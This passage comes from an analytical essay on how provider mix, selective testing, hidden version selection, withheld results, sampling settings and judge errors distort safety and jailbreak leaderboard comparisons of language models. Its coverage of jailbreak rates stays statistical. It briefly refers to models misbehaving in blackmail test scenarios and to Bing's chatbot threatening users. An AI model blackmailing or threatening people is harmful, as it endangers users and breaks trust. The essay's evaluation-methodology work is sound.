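The numerator of eta-squared measures how far the providers' averages are from the overall average, and the denominator does the same for individual models. A provider with only one model has an average equal to that model's rate, so the provider accounts for all of that model's difference from the overall average. If each of the 21 models came from a different provider, eta-squared would be 100% whatever the rates were.

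With $k$ providers and $N$ models, assigning the provider names to models at random gives an average eta-squared of

$$\frac{k-1}{N-1}=\frac{11}{20}=55\%.$$

Chance alone would thus account for most of the 65.3%. A standard correction, epsilon-squared, removes the share expected by chance. It is the same calculation as the adjusted $R^2$ that regression software prints:

$$\varepsilon^2=1-(1-\eta^2)\frac{N-1}{N-k}=1-0.347\times\frac{20}{9}\approx 0.23.$$

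The corrected share is about 23%, and even that estimate is uncertain. If providers made no difference and the rates were roughly normally distributed, about a quarter of such studies would still have an eta-squared of 65.3% or more.

The comparison with size is also uneven, because provider names give the analysis 11 free parameters to fit the data and size gives it one. By chance alone, providers would be expected to explain 55% of the variation and size 5%, a ratio of 11 to 1. After the same correction, the share for size falls slightly below zero, so the ratio of 57.5 is no longer meaningful. Failure First notes that 21 models are too few to detect a small effect of size.

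The rates for individual models show how little the provider averages can support. OpenAI's three listed models ranged from 15.3% to 51.7%. That 36-point spread is larger than the 30-point gap between Anthropic's average of 9.0% and Nvidia's of 38.8%, which Failure First highlights as a fourfold difference in risk. Two of Mistral's models had rates of 0% and 29.5%, and Failure First suspects that the one with 0% was too small to understand the prompts. Nvidia's models varied much less, from 35.9% to 40.8%.

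Failure First also discloses that it tested different providers with partly different prompts. It argues that prompts alone are unlikely to produce such a large effect. But the effect is only about ten points above chance, which is small enough for differences in prompt difficulty to matter.

Providers may still differ a great deal. A corrected share of 23% would be worth knowing if a larger study confirmed it, and the data are also compatible with a much larger share. The study would have been more informative if its 21 models had come from only four providers, because it could then have measured how much models from the same provider differ. Instead, OpenAI, Nvidia and Mistral together supplied at least eight of the models, so at least five of the other nine providers had only one each.

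### Eight of the top ten places

Cisco launched a public security leaderboard in March 2026. Its creators, Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley, explain that the combined score gives equal weight to a model's resistance to single prompts and its resistance to attacks spread over a conversation. Cisco tests the models without added safeguards, except for filters that some cloud services apply and Cisco cannot switch off.

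*Anthropic takes 8 spots in top 10 most secure LLMs* (Ortiz, 2026) reported that Anthropic dominated Cisco's leaderboard on launch day. OpenAI had the other two places in the top ten. Later that month, *Cisco Built an LLM Security Leaderboard* (Shvartsman) counted seven Claude models in the top ten, after two small versions of GPT-5.4 had entered at seventh and eighth. These counts depend on how many models each provider has in the table. Cisco's August 2026 model list has 107 entries from 15 providers.

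| Provider | Entries | Places expected in a top ten by chance | Most places it could hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 | 1.9 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 17 | 1.6 | 10 |
| Mistral | 12 | 1.1 | 10 |
| xAI | 12 | 1.1 | 10 |
| Meta | 10 | 0.9 | 10 |
| Amazon | 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek, Google, Nvidia | 4 each | 0.4 each | 4 each |
| Cohere, Microsoft, MiniMax, Z.ai | 3 each | 0.3 each | 3 each |
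| Moonshot | 2 | 0.2 | 2 |

The third column is ten times a provider's share of the entries, which is the number of places expected by chance. For Anthropic this is $10\times17/107\approx1.6$, far below seven or eight. The August list is newer than the March rankings, but that can't explain so large a gap. If the March table had contained all 17 Claude models and only 40 others, the expected number would still have been only about three. OpenAI has more entries than Anthropic, and its two places at launch were about what chance would give it.

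Anthropic needed many entries to take eight of the top ten places, but the number of entries does not fully explain its success. Only five of the 15 providers have at least eight models on the list. Google has four, three of which are small open-weight Gemma models, so it could not have held more than four places however safe its models were. Counting top-ten places can therefore favor a provider that has many models and has had all of them tested by Cisco.

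The strength of the evidence depends on how correlated the scores of a provider's models are. If the 107 entries were shuffled at random, seven or more Claude models would land in the top ten about once in 15,000 shuffles. That calculation treats the 17 Claude models as independent. If each provider's models instead had identical scores, the table would consist of 15 blocks, one per provider. With the blocks in random order, Anthropic would hold at least seven of the top ten places about once in 11 times, whenever it came first or came second behind a provider with no more than three entries. The actual correlation is somewhere between these extremes. The top three models at launch were Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, all from the same generation, which suggests that the models' scores are not independent.

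Longer catalogues also help when a chart shows only each provider's best model. The security company F5 draws its monthly trends this way in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, using each provider's highest-scoring model in that month's top ten. Suppose two providers are equally good and their models' scores vary independently with a standard deviation of eight points. The best of 17 models would on average be about 14 points above the common average, and the best of four about eight points above it. The provider with more models would seem to lead by six points. (In November 2026, six of F5's top ten were Claude models, so Anthropic's strong showing is not peculiar to Cisco's prompts.)

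### Fifteen entries from five providers

Cisco's report of May 2026 has a smaller and more uneven selection. Conley and Chang chose 15 entries, all of them closed models.

| Provider | Entries | Models | Share of all single prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | 33% |
| OpenAI | 4 | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano | 27% |
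| Amazon | 3 | Nova Micro, Nova Lite, Nova 2 Lite | 20% |
| xAI | 2 | Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on and with reasoning off | 13% |
| Google | 1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 7% |

A comparison of provider averages would compare Google's flagship with three of Amazon's smaller models. Nova Pro and Nova Premier are on Cisco's leaderboard but not in this report. Google has only one entry, so an analyst cannot estimate how much its models vary or calculate a standard error for its average.

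The two xAI entries are one model tested with reasoning on and off. The attack success rate in long conversations was 45 points lower with reasoning on, so the entries are not duplicates. But both come from one training process, and counting them as two models would overstate how much Cisco has learned about xAI's safety training.

The report's title says that frontier closed models "collapse" under repeated attacks, which is a claim about a class of models. For a claim of that kind, an analyst can extend the formula for effective sample size to several providers. If provider $k$ has $m_k$ of the $N$ models, and only models from the same provider are correlated, then

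$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N^2}{N+r\sum_k m_k(m_k-1)}.$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the 15 entries provide as much information as $225/(15+0.5\times40)\approx6.4$ independent models. The same calculation gives about 17 for the 107 entries on the August leaderboard. Both figures are too high if models from different companies also fail in similar ways, as the study of correlated errors suggests.

The selection also affects the report's figures for kinds of attack and kinds of content. Conley and Chang calculate these figures by pooling all attempts, and every entry received the same number of single prompts, so Anthropic's models have five times the weight of Google's. If a kind of prompt works well on Gemini and badly on Claude, the pooled figure will make it look like a minor weakness. Giving each provider a weight of one fifth would be just as defensible and could change the order of the figures.

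Conley and Chang describe their study as comparative, not causal, and warn that rankings may shift with new runs or model updates. The mix of providers isn't a problem for the study's main purpose, which is to show how 15 particular configurations respond to two kinds of attack, but it is a problem when a reader uses the same table to rank five companies.

### Do Phare's results show that newer models are safer?

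The company Giskard runs a safety benchmark called Phare, which tests models in English, French and Spanish. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models with the original version, which covered false statements, social bias and harmful advice. Giskard later added tests for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past a model's safeguards. It also added reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

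Giskard's *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (December 2025) reported that progress on security was stagnating. The *In-depth Analysis* on Giskard's website, in a copy from August 2026 covering more than 50 models, states that recent models and larger models are both "generally safer". Much of the apparent contradiction arises because the two reports use different measures.

| Results | Model size | Release date |
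|---|---|---|
| December 2025, jailbreaks | no meaningful correlation with resistance | reasoning models better against some attacks |
| December 2025, false statements | gap between small and large models narrowing | newest flagships no better on facts than those of 18 months before |
| December 2025, bias | no relationship | little or no progress |
| December 2025, harmful content | larger models better | newer models better |
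| August 2026, overall | larger models "generally safer" | recent models "generally safer", $R^2=0.27$ |

The finding that size did not matter was about jailbreaks, and the newer statement is about safety as a whole, so both can be true. Even in December, larger models did better on harmful content. Giskard found that less capable models were better at resisting jailbreaks that encode the request, probably because they could not decode it. Giskard also makes an exception for these attacks in the August summary.

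The overall trend is moderate, since an $R^2$ of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52. With 50 independent models, a rough 95% interval for that correlation would run from 0.28 to 0.70. But the models came from ten named providers, and if they carried only as much information as ten independent models, the interval would run from −0.16 to 0.87, which includes zero.

The website's summary is also a poor guide to individual measures. In a copy of the page from March 2026, the same sentence about recent models being generally safer appears next to the results for bias, where Giskard gives an $R^2$ of 0.00 for release date. The sentence describes the trend as inconsistent but lists only misinformation, factual accuracy and coded jailbreaks as exceptions.

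Jailbreak resistance differed much more clearly by provider than by model size. In December, every Anthropic model resisted more than 75% of jailbreaks. Every Google model except Gemini 3 Pro resisted fewer than half, and one resisted only 27%. Every Claude model therefore did better than every older Google model. This is stronger evidence than a gap between two averages, because it does not depend on how many old or small models went into each average. Gemini 3 Pro's result shows that one release can change a provider's record.

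Anthropic's models also had near-perfect scores on harmful content, and Giskard notes that they did better than others on several measures. One provider could therefore be responsible for much of the overall improvement over time. High scores alone would not produce this trend unless Anthropic's models also made up a larger share of the recent models than of the old ones, or improved faster than the rest. An $R^2$ for all the providers together cannot distinguish either of these from an improvement across the industry.

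### Leaving out one provider at a time

In a leave-one-provider-out analysis, an analyst repeats the calculation once for each provider, leaving out all of that provider's models, to test whether the result depends on any one provider.

In an invented example with four providers, Fir, Larch and Rowan each released one model a year from 2024 to 2026, and all nine models have a violation rate of 40%. Maple released three models in 2026, each with a rate of 10%. A line fitted to all 12 models falls by 8.2 percentage points a year, although no provider has improved.

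| Provider left out | Change in violation rate per year |
|---|---|
| none | −8.2 points |
| Fir | −10 points |
| Larch | −10 points |
| Rowan | −10 points |
| Maple | 0 points |

The trend disappears when all three of Maple's models are left out. Leaving out one model at a time would have shown this dependence on Maple much less clearly, because at least two of its models would always have remained.

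The analysis also gives a more realistic margin of error. If $\hat\theta_{(k)}$ is the estimate without provider $k$, and $\bar\theta$ is the average of the $K$ such estimates, the grouped jackknife estimates the standard error as

$$\sqrt{\frac{K-1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\hat\theta_{(k)}-\bar\theta\right)^2}.$$

In the example this is 7.5 points, almost as large as the trend. Ordinary regression, which treats the 12 models as independent, gives 4.2 points. The jackknife estimate is rough with only four providers, but it correctly shows that the data contain very little evidence of a general improvement.

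Researchers already use a similar method to check predictions. In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) measured how alike language models are by comparing how they continue the same short pieces of text, then used these similarities to predict benchmark scores. Because scores can be highly correlated within a family, they fitted the prediction to all families but one and tested it on the family left out. Holding out individual models at random would usually have left close relatives of the tested model in the remaining data, making the predictions look more accurate than they were.

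A useful check for Phare would be to refit the trend line against release date without Anthropic, then without each of the other nine providers in turn, separately for jailbreaks and for the overall score. If the trend stayed about the same each time, no single provider could be its cause. If it disappeared without Anthropic, "newer models are safer" would be a misleading summary of a result about one company. Anthropic's results could not then represent the other providers', but that would not make them wrong or justify discarding them.

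A large change in a result after removing a provider can also be due to the smaller sample. Removing Anthropic from Cisco's May 2026 cohort takes away a third of the entries. The remaining ten come from four providers, one of which has a single model, so any estimate from them would be unstable. A small change is not conclusive either, because another provider may affect the result in the same way as the one removed.

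The analyst must also decide which models to leave out together. Removing only Meta's own models from the hospital-robot study, for example, would leave in the medical models that other organisations had built on Llama, which probably share some of its weaknesses. Grouping models by the company that trained them last may be right for a question about safety training, but for inherited weaknesses it is better to group all the models that descend from the same base model. Yax and colleagues' method recovered known family relationships among 111 open and 45 closed models, so it could help to find such groups when a provider does not disclose its base model.

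## Who decides which models are tested, and how does that bias the result?

Leaving out one provider at a time shows how much a result depends on the models in a table, but not how the result would change if missing models were added. Every published comparison covers a selected set of models, and it is biased if the selection depends on the models' safety or on something related to it.

Evaluators, developers and leaderboard operators make four different choices that affect which scores a reader sees.

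| Choice | Who makes it | How it can bias a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Which models to test | evaluators | over-represents famous models and can make capability and safety look opposed |
| Which version of a model to submit | developers | favours developers that try many versions |
| Which results to publish | developers | favours developers that withhold bad results |
| Which old models to withdraw | developers and leaderboard operators | favours groups whose worst old models are gone, and distorts trends over time |

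### Testing the models that stand out

Evaluators cannot test every model, so they tend to choose well-known ones. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports that independent evaluators tested American models most, followed by Chinese models, and attributes this mainly to popularity. Even the database of 5,816 models that *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) assembled from public sources over-represents the largest models. Company comparisons such as the AI Safety Index have the same problem, because they grade only the companies selected for evaluation.

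A model can become well known for being capable or for being safe. If evaluators select models for either reason, selection is a collider, a common effect of two factors. Suppose that out of 100 models, 50 are capable, 50 have strong safety training, and the two traits are unrelated. Evaluators select every model with at least one of the traits.

| Models | Strong safety training (violation rate 10%) | Weak safety training (violation rate 40%) | Average of all models | Average of listed models |
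|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | 25 | 25 | 25% | 25% |
| Less capable | 25 | 25, none of them listed | 25% | 10% |

Among all 100 models, capability makes no difference to the violation rate and is uncorrelated with strong safety training. Among the 75 listed models, the capable ones have a violation rate 15 points higher, and the correlation between capability and strong safety training is −0.5. A reader who saw only the listed models could easily conclude, wrongly in this example, that capable models are more dangerous or that safety training makes models less capable.

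Using more prompts would not help, because every listed score is already correct. Adjusting for capability would not help either, since the only less capable models in the table are the safe ones. The evaluators would have to test some of the unremarkable models. If they listed a share $q$ of those 25, the average for less capable models would be

$$\frac{10+40q}{1+q}.$$

Listing just five of them ($q=0.2$) would raise that average to 15% and cut the false gap from 15 points to 10.

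Wang and colleagues found a weaker link between capability and misbehaviour in the blackmail scenarios after they added more models. This kind of selection might explain the change if the models they tested first were the better-known ones.

### Twenty-seven private versions of Llama 4

The best-documented case of developers choosing among versions comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, sees responses from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then gives each model $i$ a strength $\pi_i$, chosen to fit the votes as well as possible under the rule

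$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}.$$

Chatbot Arena's votes measure which responses people prefer, not how safe the models are. What happened there is therefore evidence about how selection works, but not about any model's safety scores.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that developers could test several unreleased versions of a model at once, under disguised names, and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Between January and March 2025, Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, and 16 more on the leaderboard for models that process images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard, and no academic laboratory had any. (Most of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the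 leaderboard, as the paper discloses.)

Choosing the best of several scores gives an advantage even if the versions are identical. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models scored between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena replies that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the 17-point difference is ordinary statistical noise. This is correct, but a developer can exploit that noise by publishing the higher score. If the margins of about ±21 points are 95% intervals, a developer would gain about six points on average by choosing the better of two identical copies, and about 21 points by choosing the best of 27.

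The size of the advantage from testing more versions is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports simulated gains of about 100 points for ten versions in one summary and about 50 points for 20 versions in the text. Arena objects that these figures depend on the researchers' arbitrary choice of how much the simulated versions differ. Arena estimates that testing 50 versions gives a boost of about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the boost disappears as new users vote.

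New votes remove the part of the advantage that comes from luck. They don't remove real differences between versions, so a developer that tries 27 versions is still more likely to find a popular one. Arena considers this good because it helps developers find their best model. A buyer can agree if the company releases the version that earned the score, but there is reason to doubt that companies always do. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

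For someone comparing two companies' methods, the best of 27 versions against a rival's only version remains an unequal comparison, however many people vote.

Arena also denies favouring large companies. It says that any provider may test as many versions as capacity allows, that it helped Cohere test nine, and that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024. But it has promised to state explicitly that all providers may test several versions, which suggests that the earlier policy was unclear. When a developer has tested more than ten versions in parallel, Arena plans to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in after the release.

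### How much does the best of many tries inflate a score?

A developer can run public safety benchmarks itself, so it could select versions by their safety scores without a leaderboard. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) notes that developers run their evaluations many times before a release, partly to choose the version. Outsiders can't see how often safety scores affect that choice.

Suppose a developer has ten candidate versions of a model, all with a true violation rate of 20%, and tests each on 200 prompts. The standard error of each score is about 2.8 points. If the errors in the scores have a correlation of $\rho$, the lowest of $k$ scores will on average be

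$$\mu-e_k\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho},$$

where $\mu$ is the true rate, $\sigma$ is the standard error and $e_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution (about 1.54 for ten). With independent errors, the developer can expect to publish a rate of 15.6% for a model whose true rate is 20%. With a correlation of 0.8, which is plausible if the versions fail on mostly the same prompts, the expected figure is 18%. This bias shrinks as the number of prompts grows, unlike a composition effect. With 2,000 prompts and independent errors, the expected figure would be 18.6%. A new set of prompts, used only after the developer has chosen a version, would remove the bias.

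Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, work out what this means for a published lead over a rival. They consider the least favourable case, in which all $k$ private versions are exactly as good as the rival and any lead is luck. With scores scaled to have a variance of 1, the probability that the best version leads by more than $m$ is

$$\Pr(M>m)=1-E\left[p(G)^k\right],\quad\text{where}\quad p(G)=\Phi\big((m-G)/\sqrt{1-\rho_w}\big).$$

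$M$ is the best version's lead over the rival, and $\rho_w$ is the correlation between the scores of any two versions. $G$ is the part of the lead that all the versions share, for example because the rival had bad luck with the test's questions. It is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance $1+\rho_w-2\rho_b$, where $\rho_b$ is the correlation between a version's score and the rival's. $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$.

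For a given $G$, $p(G)$ is the probability that one version's lead stays below $m$, and $p(G)^k$ is the probability that all $k$ leads do. Averaging $p(G)^k$ over the possible values of $G$ and subtracting the result from 1 gives the probability that at least one lead exceeds $m$. If the versions are nearly identical, $\rho_w$ is close to 1 and extra tries barely raise this probability, because the scores rise and fall together.

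For a single try, a lead of about 1.64 standard errors is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. With $\rho_b=0.5$ and a range of illustrative values for $\rho_w$, Yang and Chen find that 27 correlated tries are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones. The required lead therefore rises to between 2.3 and 2.8 standard errors.

They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average accuracy on six capability benchmarks. Of 394 claims that a model is better than the next-ranked model from another provider, 391 lacked statistical support even before any correction for hidden tries. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Neighbours in a crowded ranking are the hardest models to tell apart, so models at the top and bottom of the table may still be distinguishable. For readers who care about a difference of one place, ordinary sampling error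 is the main problem, and private selection matters only for the few leads that are significant before the correction.

The top-ranked model's lead was 2.61 standard errors. If its developer had tried 27 versions, the lead would remain significant only if every pair of versions had a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the formula's other inputs. Among 12 public families of related models, the highest correlation for a family's least similar pair was 0.79. But public families are weak evidence about a private one, and 27 is only a reference value taken from Meta's tests on Chatbot Arena.

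Outsiders don't know how many private versions a developer made or how correlated they were, and counting its public submissions doesn't reveal either. The formula also assumes that the developer fixed the set of versions in advance, so its guarantee doesn't apply if the developer kept making new ones in response to benchmark scores. Yang and Chen therefore report how many hidden tries a claim could survive at each level of correlation, but do not estimate how many took place.

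The correlation is easy to get wrong when a leaderboard averages several tests, as many safety indexes do. In one set of five related models, the correlation was 0.90 when all questions were pooled but only 0.46 for the average score. That average gave equal weight to a benchmark with 1,319 questions and one with 14,042, so the smaller benchmark contributed 91% of the average's sampling variance. A short test can therefore account for most of developers' opportunity to benefit from luck, even if it has a small share of the questions.

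### Results that developers do not publish

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares the results that developers of seven leading models reported on nine capability benchmarks and on nine benchmarks of safety and related topics, such as bias and factual accuracy. Developers reported 36 of the 63 possible capability results and five of the 63 possible safety results. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the safety benchmarks, and only GPT-5.2 had a result on StrongREJECT, which tests resistance to jailbreaks.

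Stanford HAI notes that the companies test safety internally but seldom publish results on shared tests. Some of the nine benchmarks date from 2021 to 2024, so developers may have replaced them with harder tests of their own. Whatever the reason, nobody can rank the seven models on safety from their developers' reports.

Analysts often average whatever results exist. This gives the right answer only if the published results are typical of all the results. If $Y$ is a model's violation rate, and $R$ is 1 when the developer publishes it and 0 otherwise, the error is

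$$E[Y\mid R=1]-E[Y]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R,Y)}{P(R=1)}.$$

Suppose a provider has five models with a rate of 10% and five with a rate of 30%, for an average of 20%. If it publishes results for four of the safer models and one of the others, the published average is 14%, six points too low. A competitor whose ten models had the same rates, but which published all of them, would report an average of 20% and appear less safe because it was more open. A reader who knew only the first provider's five published rates could conclude only that the average for all ten models was between 7% and 57%.

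An analyst could correct for the provider's decisions by comparing models of the same size and date if those decisions depended only on size and date. But if they depended on the results, the published data would not be enough to correct the error.

Developers' reporting probably depends on how the results would look. Reuel and colleagues studied reporting on social impacts, including bias, harmful content, privacy and environmental effects. They rated the detail of 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, mostly independent, on a scale from 0 to 3. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and independent ones 2.64. One developer told them that companies stay silent about environmental impact to avoid looking bad. Another said that developers often run such evaluations only if they help a product or its business results, or if regulation requires them.

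These ratings measure how much developers disclosed, not whether the missing results were bad. The problem may also be smaller for violation rates than for other topics, because harmful content was the category that developers and independent evaluators covered most consistently. One interviewee said companies test it intensively.

Direct evidence on safety scores is limited. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without the usual safety report, it told Fortune (2025) that it had tested the model before release, so it had results that the public could not see. OpenAI published its report on Deep Research weeks after the product's launch. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) says that Microsoft never published a report on the 2023 episode in which its Bing chatbot threatened users. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes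 an index of AI agents in which only four have safety reports of their own. These cases show that developers delay or withhold safety information, but none shows a developer publishing its good safety scores while hiding the bad ones.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested statistically for selective reporting and found no clear sign of it. It estimated models' abilities separately from benchmarks that developers are known to optimise for and from other benchmarks. If developers were inflating their scores on the first group, the two estimates should differ, but the differences were not much larger than those between random groups of benchmarks. However, the test concerned capability, and companies publish far fewer results for safety.

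Using only independent results avoids some of these problems. In the database behind *Evaluation Cards*, developers were the sole source for only 0.8% of entries on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% for benchmarks of AI agents. But 98.2% of all model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party, so readers can rarely check one source against another.

Independent researchers have biases too. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that they have more reason to publish a successful new attack than a failed one, while a developer has reason to describe the defences it tested and leave out the attacks it did not try. A table that combines one model's rate from an attack paper with another's from its developer's report would therefore be biased against the first model and in favour of the second. Open-weight models are particularly exposed to the bias in attack papers, since researchers can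 attack their parameters directly, which they can't do with a closed model.

Predicting missing scores does not solve the problem of selective reporting. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* collected public scores for 84 leading models on 133 benchmarks and found scores for only 23.3% of the model-benchmark pairs. Its method predicts a missing score to within about 4.6 points. The paper measured that accuracy by hiding published scores, so it may not hold for scores that a developer chose to withhold.

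### Models that disappear

Developers shut down old models, and leaderboards stop testing them. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of Chatbot Arena's 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. This had happened to 80% of proprietary models and 88% to 89% of the others. Arena has promised to mark retired models clearly.

Retiring a model biases the results more if the test changes afterwards. The share of prompts on Chatbot Arena in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a model retired early kept a score based mostly on English. In a simulation with four models, Singh and colleagues changed the mix of tasks halfway through and retired one model at that point. The final ranking was completely different from the one with all four models kept in. Most safety tests score each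 model separately, so retiring one model does not affect another's score. But if a safety leaderboard makes its prompts harder and keeps the old scores, its retired models will look safer than they would on the new prompts.

Withdrawals can also create a gap between closed and open-weight models. Suppose each group has two old models with a violation rate of 40% and two new ones with a rate of 10%. If the developers shut down the old closed models, a new study will find an average of 10% for closed models and 25% for open-weight ones, because the old open-weight models can still be tested. The 15-point gap is a composition effect, and it disappears if the study compares only the new models.

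The measured trend over time depends on which old models are still available to test. Suppose two old models had unsafe behavior rates of 20% and 40%, and new models have a rate of 10%. The average improvement is 20 percentage points, but a study that can test only the safer old model will find 10 points, and one that can test only the other will find 30. GPT-3.5 Turbo was one of the old models still available for the hospital-robot study.

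## Do the settings, the judge and the choice of tests affect all models equally?

Even if evaluators tested every model and published every result, a comparison could mislead because the test distorts some models' scores more than others'. Let $b_A$ and $b_B$ be the errors that a test adds to the violation rates of models A and B. Sampling error aside,

$$\text{measured gap}=\text{true gap}+(b_A-b_B).$$

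If a test makes both models look five points worse than they are, both rates are wrong but the gap between them is right. If it makes only one of them look five points worse, the gap is wrong by five points. A large flaw that affects every model equally can therefore distort a ranking less than a small flaw that affects only some.

A change to a test rarely adds the same number of points to every model's rate, but it sometimes adds a similar amount to every model's log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. When Pal put harmful requests inside adversarial templates, the attack success rate rose by 7.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 59.0 for the smallest Qwen model. The increases in log-odds were much more alike, between 1.7 and 2.9 for all 12 models. If a harder test adds 2 to the log-odds of two models whose rates are 2% and 12%, the new rates are about 13% and 50%. The order is the same, but the gap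 has grown from 10 points to 37. In Pal's data, the models ranked almost the same on the plain requests as on the templates, with a rank correlation of 0.96. A reader who only wants to know which model is safer could have used either test, but the size of the difference between models depends heavily on the test.

### Settings

Language models usually pick each word at random, favoring likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick less likely ones. Pal left the temperature at each model's default, which was 0.6 for the small Llama models, 0.7 for the small Qwen models and 1.0 for the Gemini models. Phi-3.5-mini's default was to always pick the most likely word.

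The effect of temperature depends on how many responses the tester collects per prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues tested two Llama 2 models on 100 harmful prompts under 49 combinations of sampling settings, collecting 49 responses per prompt under each combination. When they counted one response per prompt, the attack success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. When they counted a prompt as a success if any of the 49 responses was harmful, the rate rose with temperature. This is because higher temperatures raised the chance of a harmful response from almost zero to a small value for many prompts, which made at least one harmful response likely in 49 tries.

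Collecting the same number of responses from every model does not make the comparison fair either. Suppose one model has a 20% chance of responding harmfully each time it answers a prompt, while another always responds harmfully to a fifth of the prompts and never to the rest. With one response per prompt, both models respond harmfully to 20% of prompts. With ten responses per prompt, the first gives at least one harmful response to $1-0.8^{10}\approx 89\%$ of prompts, while the second still does so for only 20%.

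Compression also affects models unequally. Pal cites earlier work in which storing parameters in four bits usually changed refusals only mildly, but a comparison of two particular models can't rely on that pattern. In Kadadekar's study of compressed models, the refusal rate of one version of Llama 3.2 1B fell by 68 points.

Filters outside the model can reverse a safety ranking. Suppose one provider trains its model to refuse, which lowers its violation rate to 10%. A second provider's model has a rate of 30%, but a filter blocks four-fifths of its unsafe responses, leaving 6%. The first provider ranks higher when the models are tested alone but lower when the finished products are tested. Conley and Chang tested models without the filters that companies add to their products, so their results are more useful to a developer building on the bare model than to someone choosing a ready-made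 chatbot.

Hosted services could also treat requests differently by country. Pal sent identical prompts through five cities, including Tokyo and San Francisco, and detected no effect of location in the three models with enough data. The test could have missed a shift of five points or more in a single city, and most of the requests went through a gateway that may have hidden the city from the company running the model.

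Turning reasoning on greatly lowered the attack success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast in Conley and Chang's tests of long conversations. The rate was 88.30% with reasoning off and 43.47% with it on, a difference of 44.83 points. On single prompts, the rate fell only about ten points, from 34.15% to 23.98%. Each entry had only about 97 conversations, with several attacks in each, but even if each conversation counted as one observation, the margin of error for the larger difference would be about 12 points.

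Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 73.35% in long conversations, between the two Grok results. If a table included only one Grok setting, that choice would determine whether xAI's model ranked above or below Google's, even though many users never see the setting.

Reasoning does not help every model this much on every test. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) told five models to reason step by step before answering 200 questions about common misconceptions, social bias and facts about AI. The change in the share of correct answers ranged from −0.4 to +5.5 points. These questions are very different from Cisco's attacks, so the two results do not conflict, but they do not justify subtracting 45 points from another model's rate just because it has a reasoning mode.

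### How a judge's mistakes create a gap

A judge misses some unsafe responses and flags some safe ones. Its sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of unsafe responses it flags, and its false-positive rate, $F$, is the share of safe responses it flags.

Suppose that a model gives 1,000 responses, of which 200 are unsafe, and that the judge's sensitivity is 0.9. It correctly flags 180 of the 200. If its false-positive rate is 2%, it also flags 16 of the 800 safe responses, for a total of 196 and a measured rate of 19.6%. If its false-positive rate is 12%, it flags 96 safe responses, for a total of 276 and a measured rate of 27.6%. In general, with a true rate of $\alpha$, the expected measured rate is

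$$E[\text{measured rate}]=Se\,\alpha+F\,(1-\alpha).$$

Two models with the same true rate of unsafe responses, 20%, would appear eight points apart if the judge had a false-positive rate of 2% on one and 12% on the other. False positives matter more than missed unsafe responses here because safe responses are four times as common as unsafe ones.

If the judge makes both kinds of mistake at the same rates on both models, the expected gap is

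$$(Se-F)(\alpha_A-\alpha_B).$$

If a judge flags 90% of unsafe responses and 12% of safe ones, whichever model wrote them, a true gap of ten percentage points between two models would appear as 7.8 points. Errors that affect all models equally therefore make the models look more alike, but they do not reverse the order unless the judge flags safe responses more often than unsafe ones.

Reporting a judge's overall accuracy does not rule out a false gap, because a judge can be equally accurate on two systems but too lenient with one and too strict with the other. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the first system's unsafe responses and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, while on the second system it catches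 90% and wrongly flags 30%.

Judges' error rates differ between real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges, one rule-based and the other GPT-4, often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual way of responding safely for harmful behaviour. They rarely made this error with other models.

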